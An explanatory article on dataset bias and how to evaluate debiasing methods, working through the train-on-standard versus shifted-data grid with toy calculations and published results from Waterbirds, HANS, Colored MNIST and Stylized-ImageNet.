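# Measuring debiasing methods by training and testing on standard and shifted data

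## Dataset bias, debiasing methods and the four train-test combinations

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as the name of an animal to a photograph. It learns from training data, a large collection of inputs already labeled correctly. Some features of those inputs predict the label only because of how people gathered the collection. For example, most photographs of cows show grass, so a model can label many of them correctly by detecting grass, but a model that does this fails when the cow stands on a beach. Grass is a biased cue, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but does not define it. Researchers call the general problem dataset bias. *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) compared the image collections then in use. According to *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024), it found that a model trained on one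 collection did well only on that collection.

A debiasing method changes the data, the loss or the training procedure to reduce a model's reliance on a biased cue. Testing whether it works requires data in which the cue no longer helps. One design uses two versions of a dataset. In the standard condition (S), the cue predicts the label as it does in the original data. In the shifted condition (T), the researchers have removed, weakened or reversed that relation, or have taken the data from another domain. They then train and test models on all four combinations of S and T and compare the accuracies.

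### How a model comes to rely on a biased cue

Ordinary training is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It looks for the model parameters θ that make the average loss over the n training examples as small as possible, where the loss ℓ is a penalty for a wrong or hesitant prediction:

θ_ERM = argmin over θ of (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

This formula does not distinguish the cow from the grass, because any feature that lowers the average loss is worth using. Du, He and colleagues (2022) point out in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* that models tend to pick up the easy features early in training.

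In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a network on a toy task, telling stars from moons. Every star was in the top right or bottom left of its image, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. A model could solve the task using shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or position. The network learned to use position. It did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer indicated the shape.

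The usual test could not have shown this. Researchers normally shuffle a dataset and set part of it aside for testing, so the cue is about as common in the test examples as in the training examples. If 95% of the waterbirds in a collection have water behind them, so do about 95% of those in each part. A model that uses the background can then score at least as well as one that uses the bird. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) criticised systems that answer questions about images on these grounds, because a model that had memorised the biases of the training data still reached an acceptable test score.

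He, Zha and Wang (2019) define dataset bias more exactly in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*. They divide an input x into biased features b(x) and genuine features g(x), and assume that the two are independent given the label y. A dataset is biased when p(y | b(x)), the probability of the label given the biased features, differs between the training and test distributions while p(g(x) | y) stays the same. On this definition, the problem is the relation between the feature and the label, not the feature itself. This matters especially for language, because a biased feature may still carry meaning. The lake behind a bird is irrelevant to its species, but the word "not" changes what a sentence means, so a model that ignored it would perform worse. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (He, 2022) therefore distinguishes irrelevant cues from necessary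 ones.

### Where biased cues turn up

The usual example in image classification is Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced this dataset in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, placing photographs of birds on backgrounds of land or water. Each combination of label (waterbird or landbird) and cue (the background) forms a group. Waterbirds on land are the rarest group, with 56 of the 4,795 training images. With ordinary training, a network reached 97.3% average accuracy but 60.0% worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group the model classifies least accurately.

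In natural language inference (NLI), a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for SNLI and MNLI, two widely used NLI datasets, and they often produced a contradiction by negating the premise. Negation words therefore predict contradiction in these datasets, and high word overlap between the two sentences predicts entailment. He et al. trained a classifier on the hypothesis alone, and it labelled 61.8% of the SNLI test pairs correctly. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.2%.

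In visual question answering (VQA), a model answers a question about a picture. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that in the original VQA dataset, "tennis" is the right answer to 41% of the questions that begin "What sport is", and answering "yes" to every question that begins "Do you see a" gives an accuracy of 87%. A model that received only the question scored 48.2% on this dataset, while the best full model in the paper scored 60.4%.

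More recent work concerns reward models, which score a language model's answers so that developers can use the scores to train it. A reward model learns from pairs of answers in which a judge has picked the better one. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites figures showing that the longer answer wins 56–63% of the time across open collections of such pairs. Reward models amplify this mild imbalance into a strong preference for length. Wang and colleagues tested an ordinary reward model on RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents the same answers in plainer and richer styles. The model picked the correct answer 87.6% of the time when that answer was longer or more heavily formatted than the wrong one, 70.6% when the styles matched, and 42.4%, which is below chance, when the wrong answer had the richer style.

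Researchers have also studied similar cues other than length. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) tests reward models on wrong answers that flatter the user, and *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes AI agents that learn to call a tool in response to a superficial cue.

### Families of debiasing methods

The simplest remedy is to change how much each group counts in training. Subsampling discards examples from the larger groups until all groups are as small as the smallest, while reweighting keeps every example and multiplies the loss on the rare ones. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, found that these methods are competitive with much more elaborate ones. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) found that once a network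 is large enough to fit all its training data, enlarging it further lowers worst-group error under subsampling but raises it under reweighting. Wang and colleagues reweight individual pairs of answers, using an estimate of how each pair affects the model's losses on RM-Bench. They gained 14.2 points on the hard comparisons and lost 14.0 on the easy ones, but they used RM-Bench both to set the weights and to measure the result.

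Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) replaces the average in the ERM formula with a maximum, and so minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

θ_DRO = argmin over θ of max over groups g of (average loss in g)

Sagawa and colleagues found that the Group DRO and ERM objectives coincide when a large network fits every training example, because the loss is then near zero in all groups. On CelebA, a set of face photographs in which hair colour is the label and gender is the cue, Group DRO with default settings scored 41.1% on the worst group, the same as ERM. With a strong penalty on large weights, which kept the network from fitting every example, Group DRO scored 86.7% and ERM scored 37.8%.

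Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer of a network, which weighs the features that the earlier layers extract. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) train a network by ERM, then replace its last layer with one fitted on a small set in which all groups are equally large. The method relies on their finding that the ERM network still learns the genuine features. A model trained on Waterbirds scored 73.8% on its worst group with ordinary test images, but 93.7% when the backgrounds were replaced with plain grey. DFR reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.9% on Waterbirds, against 91.4% for Group DRO and 74.9% for ERM. Their ERM figure is about 15 points above the one Sagawa and colleagues gave for the same dataset, presumably because the training settings differed. DFR is less reliable when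 the mix of images within a group changes, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports a substantial decline on coloured handwritten digits.

Counterfactual examples are meant to weaken the cue in the data itself. An annotator alters an example just enough to change its label, so that whatever stays the same now appears with both labels. For VQA, Goyal and colleagues asked workers to find a second, similar picture for which the same question has a different answer. A model that ignores the picture must get one of the two wrong. Results with text are mixed, and He gives a case in which editing strengthened an existing cue. Contradictions made up 52% of NLI pairs with a negation word in the original data and 66% in the edited data, perhaps because inserting "not" is an easy edit.

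It is also possible to train the model beside a bias-only model. He and colleagues first train a classifier on biased features alone, such as the hypothesis without its premise, and freeze it. They then train the main model on the full input, but compute the loss from the combined prediction of the two:

p(y | x) ∝ p_bias(y | x) × p_debiased(y | x)

Residual fitting drops p_bias at test time and uses p_debiased alone. The method is named for what happens in training, where the main model learns mostly from examples that the cue cannot explain. When the bias-only model already gives the right label with near certainty, the combined prediction is also right, so the gradient is close to zero and the main model learns almost nothing from the example. When the bias-only model spreads its probability evenly over the labels, the combined prediction equals p_debiased and training goes on as usual.

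He and colleagues tried this on BERT, a pretrained language model, with MNLI as training data and a bias-only model built from hand-picked features such as word overlap. They tested it on HANS, a set of sentence pairs with high word overlap that includes many non-entailments. On pairs whose sentences use the same words but differ in meaning ("The doctor visited the lawyer" and the reverse), the F1 score for non-entailment (precision and recall combined, out of 100) rose from 7.8 to 70.9. Accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.5% to 81.7%. The method requires some idea of what the cue is. It also fails if the cue predicts every training label, because no residual is left to fit. According to *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025), researchers have since used the same kind of product in reward models to separate the length of an answer from what people wanted in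 it.

### The four cells

Suppose a dataset contains drawn objects with two equally common labels. An object's shape indicates the correct label 85% of the time in every version of the data. Its colour indicates the correct label 95% of the time in the standard data but 50% of the time in the shifted data, so colour is uninformative there. Given the label, whether the shape is misleading is independent of whether the colour is.

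In the standard data, colour is right and shape wrong in 0.95 × 0.15 = 14.25% of the images, while shape is right and colour wrong in only 0.05 × 0.85 = 4.25%. Whenever the two disagree, then, colour is the better bet, and the best model trained on these data follows colour every time. In the shifted data colour carries no information, and the best model follows shape. Testing both models on both conditions gives four accuracies, in percent:

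| | Tested on standard data (S) | Tested on shifted data (T) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on standard data (S) | SS = 95 | ST = 50 |
| Trained on shifted data (T) | TS = 85 | TT = 85 |

The first letter gives the training condition and the second gives the test condition. In *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023) use SS, ST and TT this way for shifts between domains of text. They call SS minus ST the source drop (here 45 points) and TT minus ST the target drop (here 35 points). TS, the fourth combination, is named the same way.

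A random split of the standard data measures only SS, where the colour model's 95% accuracy looks excellent. Anyone who compared the two models on the standard test set would choose the colour model over the shape model, which scores 85%, and would get a model that does no better than chance on the shifted data. Worst-group accuracy can reveal this problem without a second dataset, provided that someone has recorded the colours. The colour model scores 0% on the 5% of standard images whose colour contradicts the label, while the shape model scores 85% in every group.

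Goyal and colleagues reported VQA results for three of the four combinations. Their strongest model scored 60.4% when trained and tested on the original data, 54.2% when trained on the original data and tested on the balanced data, and 56.1% when trained on a similar amount of balanced data and tested on the balanced data. They gave no figure for training on balanced data and testing on the original.

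A debiasing method adds a row to the table because it trains on the standard data and has its own accuracy on each test set. In the toy example, we can calculate the result of residual fitting exactly if we assume unlimited data. Because the labels are equally common and the errors are independent, p(y | colour, shape) is proportional to p(y | colour) × p(y | shape). If the bias-only model uses colour, it supplies p(y | colour), and the main model does best by learning p(y | shape). It then scores 85% on both test sets, a gain of 35 points on the shifted data and a loss of 10 on the standard data. Accuracy also fell on MNLI and on the easy half of RM-Bench's style contrasts. Standard accuracy can therefore fall even when a debiasing method works, because some of the earlier accuracy came from the cue.

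Real data, however, usually contain several biased cues, and suppressing one can increase reliance on another. When Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, penalised length while training a language model against a reward model, the answers became shorter but also overconfident, and less accurate on open-ended questions. Networks also don't always learn the best available rule. ERM models on Waterbirds score well above zero on their worst group, so they evidently use the bird as well as the background, and *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes networks that rely on one feature even though another predicts the label better. The strength of a cue is therefore a poor predictor of the four accuracies, and researchers have to train the models to measure them.

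## Constructing the shifted condition

The two versions of the toy dataset differ only in how often colour indicates the correct label. With real data, researchers can rarely change only the relation between cue and label. They have five main ways to make a shifted condition: re-split an existing dataset, write a challenge set, inject a synthetic cue, remove the cue from every example, or take data from another domain. Most of these methods also change something else that can affect accuracy.

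### Five ways to make a shift

Re-splitting needs no new data. Researchers record the label and the cue for each example, then divide the examples so that the correlation between cue and label differs between the training and test sets. VQA-CP rearranges the VQA questions in this way. Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, built "trap sets" from photographs of skin lesions. They marked seven artifacts by hand, including rulers, hair and ink markings, in about 3,500 images, then chose training and test images so that the artifacts correlate with malignancy in opposite directions. A model that uses rulers to recognise melanoma does badly on such a test set.

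Re-splitting the data leaves the photographs and diagnoses unchanged, but it controls only cues that someone has recorded. In the original data, each of the seven artifacts correlated only modestly with the diagnosis. Bissoto, Valle and Avila thought models were more likely exploiting subtle differences in equipment or procedure that people cannot see. Other features can also vary with the chosen cue. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) found that altering features such as the background changed how much gender bias a benchmark measured, and that altering features more closely linked to gender tended to change it more (r = 0.31).

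A challenge set is a test set written to contradict a suspected cue. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, introduced HANS, which targets word overlap in NLI. In the MNLI training data, they counted 2,158 entailments in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, and only 261 such pairs with another label. A model could therefore learn to answer "entailment" whenever the words overlap. HANS tests this rule and two narrower versions of it. One applies when the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise ("The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced"), and the other when it is a complete grammatical unit of the premise ("If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept"). For each rule, HANS has five templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, with 1,000 pairs generated from each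 template, or 30,000 in all.

Four models trained on MNLI labelled nearly all the entailments in HANS correctly, but mostly scored below 10% on the non-entailments, where guessing would give 50%. The words overlap in every HANS pair, and half the pairs are entailments, so overlap doesn't help predict the label across the whole set and is always misleading on the non-entailments. Researchers still use HANS. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) raised accuracy on it by up to 12.58 points with a version of DFR that needs no human group labels.

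HANS also differs from MNLI in that its sentences come from templates and it has two labels instead of three, with "neutral" and "contradiction" both counted as non-entailment. McCoy and colleagues limited the differences by using only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI in the grammatical constructions they needed. HANS is also harder for people. Crowd workers scored 76% on it, compared with 92% on MNLI in an earlier study. But they did about equally well on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%), so difficulty alone does not explain why the models failed on only one of the two.

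Injecting an artificial cue gives more control. Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021), in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn’t*, put one of three made-up marker words before each SNLI hypothesis. Each marker stood for a label, and they set the probability that it matched the correct label. The original sentences stay the same at every setting, so a model that ignores the markers should score about the same at each one. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, added a copy of the label to each hospital record as an extra feature and flipped it with a chosen probability. However, an artificial cue may be easier or harder to learn than a natural one.

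If researchers remove the cue from every example, a model trained on the shifted data cannot learn it, but the removal may also discard useful information. Bissoto, Valle and Avila replaced everything around the lesion with the average background of the training images, for both training and testing. The AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one, fell from 86.3% to 81.5%. Some of that loss may come from removing biased cues and some from removing the surrounding skin, which can be relevant to a diagnosis, but the two figures do not show how much each contributed. In text, an edit that removes the cue may also change the correct label. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore use one language model to make the smallest edit it can, a program to check that the cue is gone, and a second language model to check that the relation between the sentences is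 unchanged.

Finally, researchers can take test data from another domain, such as a hospital that supplied no training data. This is closest to what a deployed model will face, but the equipment, the patients and the share of each label may all change at once. The biased cue may also keep its relation to the label. *Spawrious* (2023) points out that in FMOW, a collection of satellite images, the test images are several years newer than the training images, but nobody has reversed the correlations in the training data. A method could remove all reliance on a cue and still gain nothing on such a test.

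### An uninformative cue or a reversed one

In the toy example, colour is right 50% of the time in the shifted data. Suppose that it is right only 10% of the time there, while shape is still right 85% of the time. The accuracies, in percent, are now:

| | Tested on standard data | Tested on reversed data |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on standard data (follows colour) | SS = 95 | ST = 10 |
| Trained on reversed data (inverts colour) | TS = 5 | TT = 90 |
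| Shape model | 85 | 85 |

The best model trained on the reversed data always picks the label that colour does not indicate, and is right 90% of the time. Using shape as well cannot raise this accuracy. Following shape gives a different answer from inverting colour only when colour and shape indicate the same label. In the reversed data, that shared label is wrong in 0.90 × 0.15 = 13.5% of the images and right in 0.10 × 0.85 = 8.5%, so inverting colour is more accurate even in these cases.

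This model is nearly always wrong on standard data, but anyone who compared models only on the reversed test set would choose it over the shape model. It is also a poor reference. SS and TT both measure only how reliable colour is, so the fact that SS is just 5 points higher doesn't show that the two tasks are about equally hard. A debiasing method that produced the shape model would score 5 points below the reference, even though it had removed all reliance on colour. The problem shows up in TS, which is 5% here and was 85% when colour was uninformative.

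In this example, the best model trained on the shifted data ignores colour as long as colour predicts the label correctly between 15% and 85% of the time in that data, because following colour or inverting it is then less accurate than using shape. But some real inputs are ambiguous, and even a weak correlation helps a model guess their labels, so it is safer to make the cue fully uninformative in the data used to train the reference model. In Zhang and colleagues' design, the injected feature disagreed with the label 90% of the time in the test environment, and they warned that a reference model trained there would learn that environment's spurious correlations.

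A reversed cue is still useful for testing, because it makes differences between methods larger. Dranker and colleagues trained BERT on two subsets of SNLI in which the marker matched the label 70% and 90% of the time. They compared ERM with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features that support the same best classifier in every subset. A third model trained on the original sentences without markers. Accuracy, in percent, depended on how often the marker matched the label in the test set:

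| | Matches 80% of the time | Matches 33% (uninformative) | Never matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without markers | 90.0 | 89.3 | 88.9 |
| ERM | 93.5 | 85.2 | 79.2 |
| IRM | 92.3 | 87.2 | 83.5 |

The model trained without markers scored nearly the same on all three test sets, so the sets are about equally hard, and the other two models' scores fell because of the markers. IRM beat ERM by 2 points when the markers were uninformative and by 4 points when they never matched the label. A reversed cue reveals less about the correct label when there are three labels than when there are two. A marker that never matches rules out only one of the three, so a model that used only the marker could score 50%.

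Reversed examples must also stay out of the training data for the methods under test. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) shows why with Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour is the biased cue. Models trained on data where colour favoured the usual label did badly when that relation was reversed. When the training data included another domain with a reversed relation, worst-case accuracy came much closer to the median.

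### Varying the strength of the bias

A test at a single strength of bias may happen to favour one method. *Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* (Bissoto, Barata and colleagues, 2022) therefore gives the trap sets an adjustable setting from 0 to 1. A setting of 0 splits the images at random, and a setting of 1 applies the trap procedure to all of them. At 0, dark corners have a correlation with malignancy of 0.12 in the training set and 0.14 in the test set. At 1, the correlations are 0.36 and −0.44. The procedure cannot reverse the correlations of all seven artifacts at once. Even at 1, gel bubbles have almost the same weak correlation with malignancy in both sets.

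At full bias, ERM reached an AUC of 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. Group DRO, with a group for each combination of artifacts and diagnosis, reached 0.68, and 0.74 when the researchers replaced the background of the test images with noise. At low bias, Group DRO did worse than ERM. Replacing the background also raised ERM above 0.72 at full bias, so the biased network must have learned useful features of the lesions as well. On four outside datasets, debiasing helped most where the images contained some of the same artifacts as the training data. The models seem to have learned to ignore those artifacts rather than to rely on medically relevant features in general.

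Dranker and colleagues separately varied the strength of the cue, the share of examples that carry it and the amount of training data. As the cue grew stronger, ERM lost more accuracy than IRM on examples where the cue was misleading. With the synthetic markers, IRM outperformed ERM only when a large share of the examples carried a marker. With natural cues and little training data, ERM did better, and the accuracy of some IRM runs fell to near chance.

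Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, found a way to strengthen bias without naming the cue. They sort a dataset into biased and "anti-biased" examples, remove the anti-biased ones from the training set and keep only those in the test set. They tried three definitions of an anti-biased example:

- a model finds it hard to learn;
- a model that sees only part of the input, such as the hypothesis, finds it hard to learn;
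- its label is in the minority among examples that a trained model represents similarly.

The control was training on a random subset of the same size as the biased one. With the minority definition on MNLI, the language model RoBERTa-large scored 71.9% on the anti-biased test set after training on the random subset, but 50.5% after training on the biased one. Biased training lowered accuracy by only about 2 points on the original test set, but from 55.7% to 2.9% on the non-entailments in HANS.

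Two debiasing methods, one that reweights examples and one that filters them, raised the 50.5% accuracy by less than a percentage point. When Reif and Schwartz returned a fifth of the anti-biased examples to the training data, the model recovered about half of the lost accuracy.

These test sets are difficult partly because the sorting is designed to find examples that models get wrong. On ANLI, another NLI dataset with three labels, RoBERTa-large scored 14.8% on the hard-to-learn examples after training on the full data, far worse than guessing. Comparing models trained on biased and random subsets is more informative, because both models are tested on the same examples.

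### Are benchmark biases too strong?

If a method's advantage depends on the strength of the bias, it matters how strong biases are in practice. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, argue that benchmarks use biases that are both stronger and more widespread than real ones. They define the magnitude of the bias for one value a of the cue, such as the colour red, as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the overall distribution of labels and the distribution among examples with that value:

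magnitude(a) = Σ over labels y of P(y) × log [P(y) / P(y | a)]

It is zero when a does not change the probabilities of the labels, and grows as a becomes more informative. The prevalence of bias in a dataset is the share of examples whose cue value has a magnitude above a chosen threshold θ:

prevalence = Σ P(a), over all values a with magnitude(a) > θ

In the standard toy data, each colour predicts the correct label 95% of the time, which gives a magnitude of 0.83 with natural logarithms. Every object has one of these colours, so the prevalence is 1. If nine objects in ten were grey and grey were almost useless for predicting the label, the prevalence would be 0.1.

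With a threshold of 0.1, Kuang and colleagues found a prevalence of 0.08 in COCO, a large image collection in which skateboards appear more often with men, and 0.15 in COMPAS, a dataset of criminal risk scores with a racial bias. The benchmarks had a prevalence of 1. They then tested methods that need no labels for the cue on milder versions of Colored MNIST. One of these is Learning from Failure (LfF), which trains a deliberately biased model alongside the main one and gives more weight to examples the biased model gets wrong. Accuracy on a balanced test set, in percent, was:

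| Bias in the training data | ERM | LfF | LfF with the proposed fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten colours match their digit 98% of the time | 53.4 | 64.6 | 68.0 |
| One colour matches its digit 98% of the time | 89.8 | 63.3 | 89.1 |
| All ten colours match their digit 50% of the time | 91.7 | 69.7 | 91.1 |
| None | 94.1 | 70.2 | 93.2 |

LfF beat ERM only under the strong, widespread bias. The other three existing methods tested showed the same pattern, both here and on a set of corrupted photographs. Kuang and colleagues trace the failure to the biased model. When few examples carry a strong cue, this model learns the digits and gets the ordinary examples right, so LfF gives those examples little weight even though they are the best evidence about the digits. The fix is to shuffle patches of each image when training the biased model, so that it cannot learn the shapes.

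The evidence that real biases are mild is weaker, because it depends on which datasets and cues are examined. Kuang and colleagues note that CelebA resembles the benchmarks when heavy make-up is the label and gender is the cue. Dranker and colleagues define prevalence by the predictions of a bias-only model and put it at about 0.82 for cues in SNLI hypotheses and 0.52 for word overlap in MNLI. Prevalence also depends on the threshold. Each colour in the third row of the table has a magnitude of about 0.37, so this "low-prevalence" dataset would have a prevalence of 1 at the threshold of 0.1 used for COCO and COMPAS.

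Results on natural datasets are also mixed. Kuang and colleagues tested Just Train Twice, which retrains a model with extra weight on the examples that ERM got wrong. Its worst-group accuracy was higher than ERM's on CelebA (73.1% against 45.6%) but lower on MNLI (73.0% against 76.4%). Zhang and colleagues tested eight methods on chest x-rays from four sources and found no consistent gain over ERM. In their experiments with altered clinical data, small gains appeared only when the spurious correlation was strong. A developer usually doesn't know how biased the training data are, so a fair test of a method should include mildly biased and unbiased data.

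### Checks before training

Several faults in the data can look like the effect of a cue, and it takes less work to find them before training any models. One is a change in label balance. Suppose a model is right on 90% of the examples with one label and 60% of those with the other. Its accuracy is 75% when the labels are equally common, but 66% when the second label makes up four fifths of the test set. The standard and shifted test sets should therefore have the same label proportions, and researchers should report accuracy for each label. After biased training, Reif and Schwartz's model scored 51.4% on HANS overall, with 99.8% on entailments and 2.9% on non-entailments.

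The labels may also be less reliable in the shifted data. Dranker and colleagues found that annotators agreed much less often on the SNLI examples where the cue was misleading. ERM scored 62.6% on these and 84.5% on examples without the cue, and some of that gap probably comes from ambiguous or wrong labels. New annotators can label a sample from both conditions to estimate the highest accuracy a model could reach on each. On HANS, three expert annotators averaged 97% accuracy.

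Both training sets should be the same size, which usually means discarding examples from the larger one. Test sets can shrink too, and Reif and Schwartz's kept only 13–21% of the original test examples. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) points out that the CelebA test set has only 180 blond men, compared with 9,767 women who are not blond, so a model's accuracy on blond men has little effect on its overall accuracy. Accuracy on so few men is also imprecise. If a model gets half of them right, the 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way.

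The last check is for leakage, where the test set contains near-copies of training examples. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs built from the HANS templates to the MNLI training data, most models did very well on HANS, but they could have memorised the templates. The researchers therefore withheld some templates from training. BERT did well on several of these but scored 0% on entailments with a passive premise, probably because the only passive premises among the added examples were non-entailments.

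Leakage can be less obvious in images. One skin-lesion atlas has close-up images of every case in its clinical photographs, so randomly splitting the combined images could put the same lesion in both the training and test sets. Researchers should divide the data by patient, template or original image before creating the shift. An edited example, such as a counterfactually revised sentence or a repainted photograph in Stylized-ImageNet, belongs in the same set as its original. Otherwise the training data for one condition may include versions of the other condition's test examples.

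## Running and reading the full train-test grid

Once researchers have both versions of a dataset, filling the four cells takes two training runs and four tests. The accuracies are comparable only if the two runs differ in their data and in nothing else. The procedure is:

1. Set aside a test set from each condition before any training.
2. Use training sets of equal size.
3. Give both models the same architecture and starting weights, and try equally many hyperparameter settings for each.
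4. Test both models on both test sets with the same code.
5. Report all four accuracies, not only the differences between them.

Architecture matters because different networks favour different features even when they learn from the same data. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compared 48 image classifiers that differed only in their training. All used ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network, with the same activation function. With the architecture fixed, many correlations that earlier studies had found between a network's biases and its accuracy on unusual images disappeared. Gavrikov and Keuper also ran every test on one system, because small differences in how software decodes or resizes an image can change the measured accuracy.

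### What each comparison answers

In the toy example with uninformative colour, SS is 95%, ST is 50%, and TS and TT are both 85%. Each pair of cells answers a different question:

| Comparison | What stays the same | Toy result (points) | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS − ST | The model | 45 | The loss of the cue, plus any extra difficulty of the shifted test |
| TT − ST | The shifted test set | 35 | The cost of having trained on standard data |
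| SS − TS | The standard test set | 10 | The benefit of having trained on standard data |
| SS − TT | Neither | 10 | How much better a model does on the standard task when each model trains for its own test |

All four cells can be combined by adding the two matched accuracies and subtracting the two mismatched ones: SS + TT − ST − TS, which is 95 + 85 − 50 − 85 = 45 points here. If the shifted test set were 5 points harder for every model, ST and TT would both fall by 5 and the result would still be 45. A training set with noisier labels would likewise lower both accuracies in its row. The result therefore measures the accuracy lost by training on one condition and testing on the other, provided that such effects are about equal for both models. It doesn't show how that loss is divided between the models. In the toy example, the model trained on standard data loses 45 points when the test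 set changes, and the other model loses none.

Papers omit TS more often than any other cell, as Goyal and colleagues did for VQA. Papers that use a challenge set often report only SS and ST, because the set was meant for testing and has no matching training data. Without TT, a low ST could simply mean that the shifted test is hard. Without TS, a high TT could mean that the model has learned a new cue, as happened when colour was reversed in the toy data.

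### ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) reported all four cells for ImageNet (IN), a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They suspected that convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the usual networks for images, recognise objects more by texture, such as fur or scales, than by shape. For the shifted condition, they repainted every photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting and called the result Stylized-ImageNet (SIN). A repainted elephant roughly keeps its outline but loses its wrinkled grey skin. Because the painting is chosen at random, its brushwork carries no information about the class.

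They scored top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the model's five most probable ones. The arrows run from training data to test data, and the figures are percentages:

| Network | IN→IN (SS) | IN→SIN (ST) | SIN→SIN (TT) | SIN→IN (TS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9 | 16.4 | 79.0 | 82.6 |
| BagNet-33 | 86.4 | 4.2 | 48.9 | 53.0 |
| BagNet-17 | 80.3 | 2.5 | 29.3 | 32.6 |
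| BagNet-9 | 70.0 | 1.4 | 10.0 | 10.9 |

The ResNet-50 trained on IN loses 76.5 points when tested on SIN instead of IN, whereas the one trained on SIN gains 3.6 points when tested on IN instead of SIN. Texture and shape both predict the class in IN, so a network can rely on texture and then do poorly when that texture is removed. In SIN only shape predicts the class, and ordinary photographs contain shape too. The colour and shape models in the toy example show the same pattern.

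However, the two ResNet-50 models started from different weights. Geirhos and colleagues began SIN training with a network already trained on ImageNet, because this gave better results. The SIN→IN model had therefore been trained on labelled ImageNet photographs before any repainted ones, while the IN→SIN model was never trained on SIN. A network trained only on SIN would probably score below 82.6% on IN. Top-5 scoring also makes the gap on ordinary photographs look smaller. When only the top-ranked class counts, the SIN-trained network scores 60.2% on IN and the IN-trained one 76.1%, a gap of about 16 points instead of 10.

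The IN→SIN cell also depends on the training recipe. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) trained ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs with random colour distortion, blur and noise, and with less tight cropping. Top-5 accuracy on SIN rose from 17.0% to 28.8% without any repainted training images, while accuracy on IN fell from 93.3% to 90.7%. In a separate experiment, networks trained on images with independent shape and texture labels learned shape at least as easily as texture. The preference for texture therefore seems to come mostly from the training images and how researchers crop and alter them.

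The BagNets test another possible explanation for the SIN-trained network's success, that repainting left some local patterns intact. A BagNet is a ResNet-50 altered so that it can only use small patches of the image, at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide in images 224 pixels wide, and cannot relate distant parts of an object. BagNet-9 reached 70.0% on IN, so tiny patches are often enough to identify the class of a photograph. It reached only 10.0% on SIN even after training on SIN, so SIN has few useful patterns at that scale. Its 1.4% on SIN after training on IN would not have been enough to show this, because patterns learned from photographs may not occur in paintings. BagNet-9 also had a smaller source drop than ResNet-50 (68.6 points against 76.5), even though it cannot use an object's overall shape, because its accuracy on IN was lower to begin with.

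Small patches can show more than texture, though. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, suppressed one kind of information at a time and measured how much of the original accuracy remained. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, and 83% when they cut the image into nine blocks and shuffled them, which destroys the overall shape. When they shuffled 36 smaller blocks, which also breaks up local shapes such as an ear or a wheel, the network kept 28% and people kept 76%. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape. Repainting a photograph probably distorts local shape along with texture, so the fall from 92.9% to 16.4% is good evidence that the network relies on local detail, but not good evidence that the detail is texture.

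### Did reliance on shape make the networks more robust?

Geirhos and colleagues also tested networks on images with conflicting cues, such as a cat's shape with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either cue, the IN-trained ResNet-50 chose the shape 22% of the time, the SIN-trained one 81% and people 96%. The SIN-trained network was also more accurate on most kinds of distorted images, which Geirhos and colleagues attributed to its use of shape. But on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 types of corruption such as noise, blur and snow, the SIN-trained network had a slightly higher mean corruption error than the IN-trained one (77.3 against 76.7), which fits that explanation poorly. Training on IN and SIN together lowered the error to 69.3.

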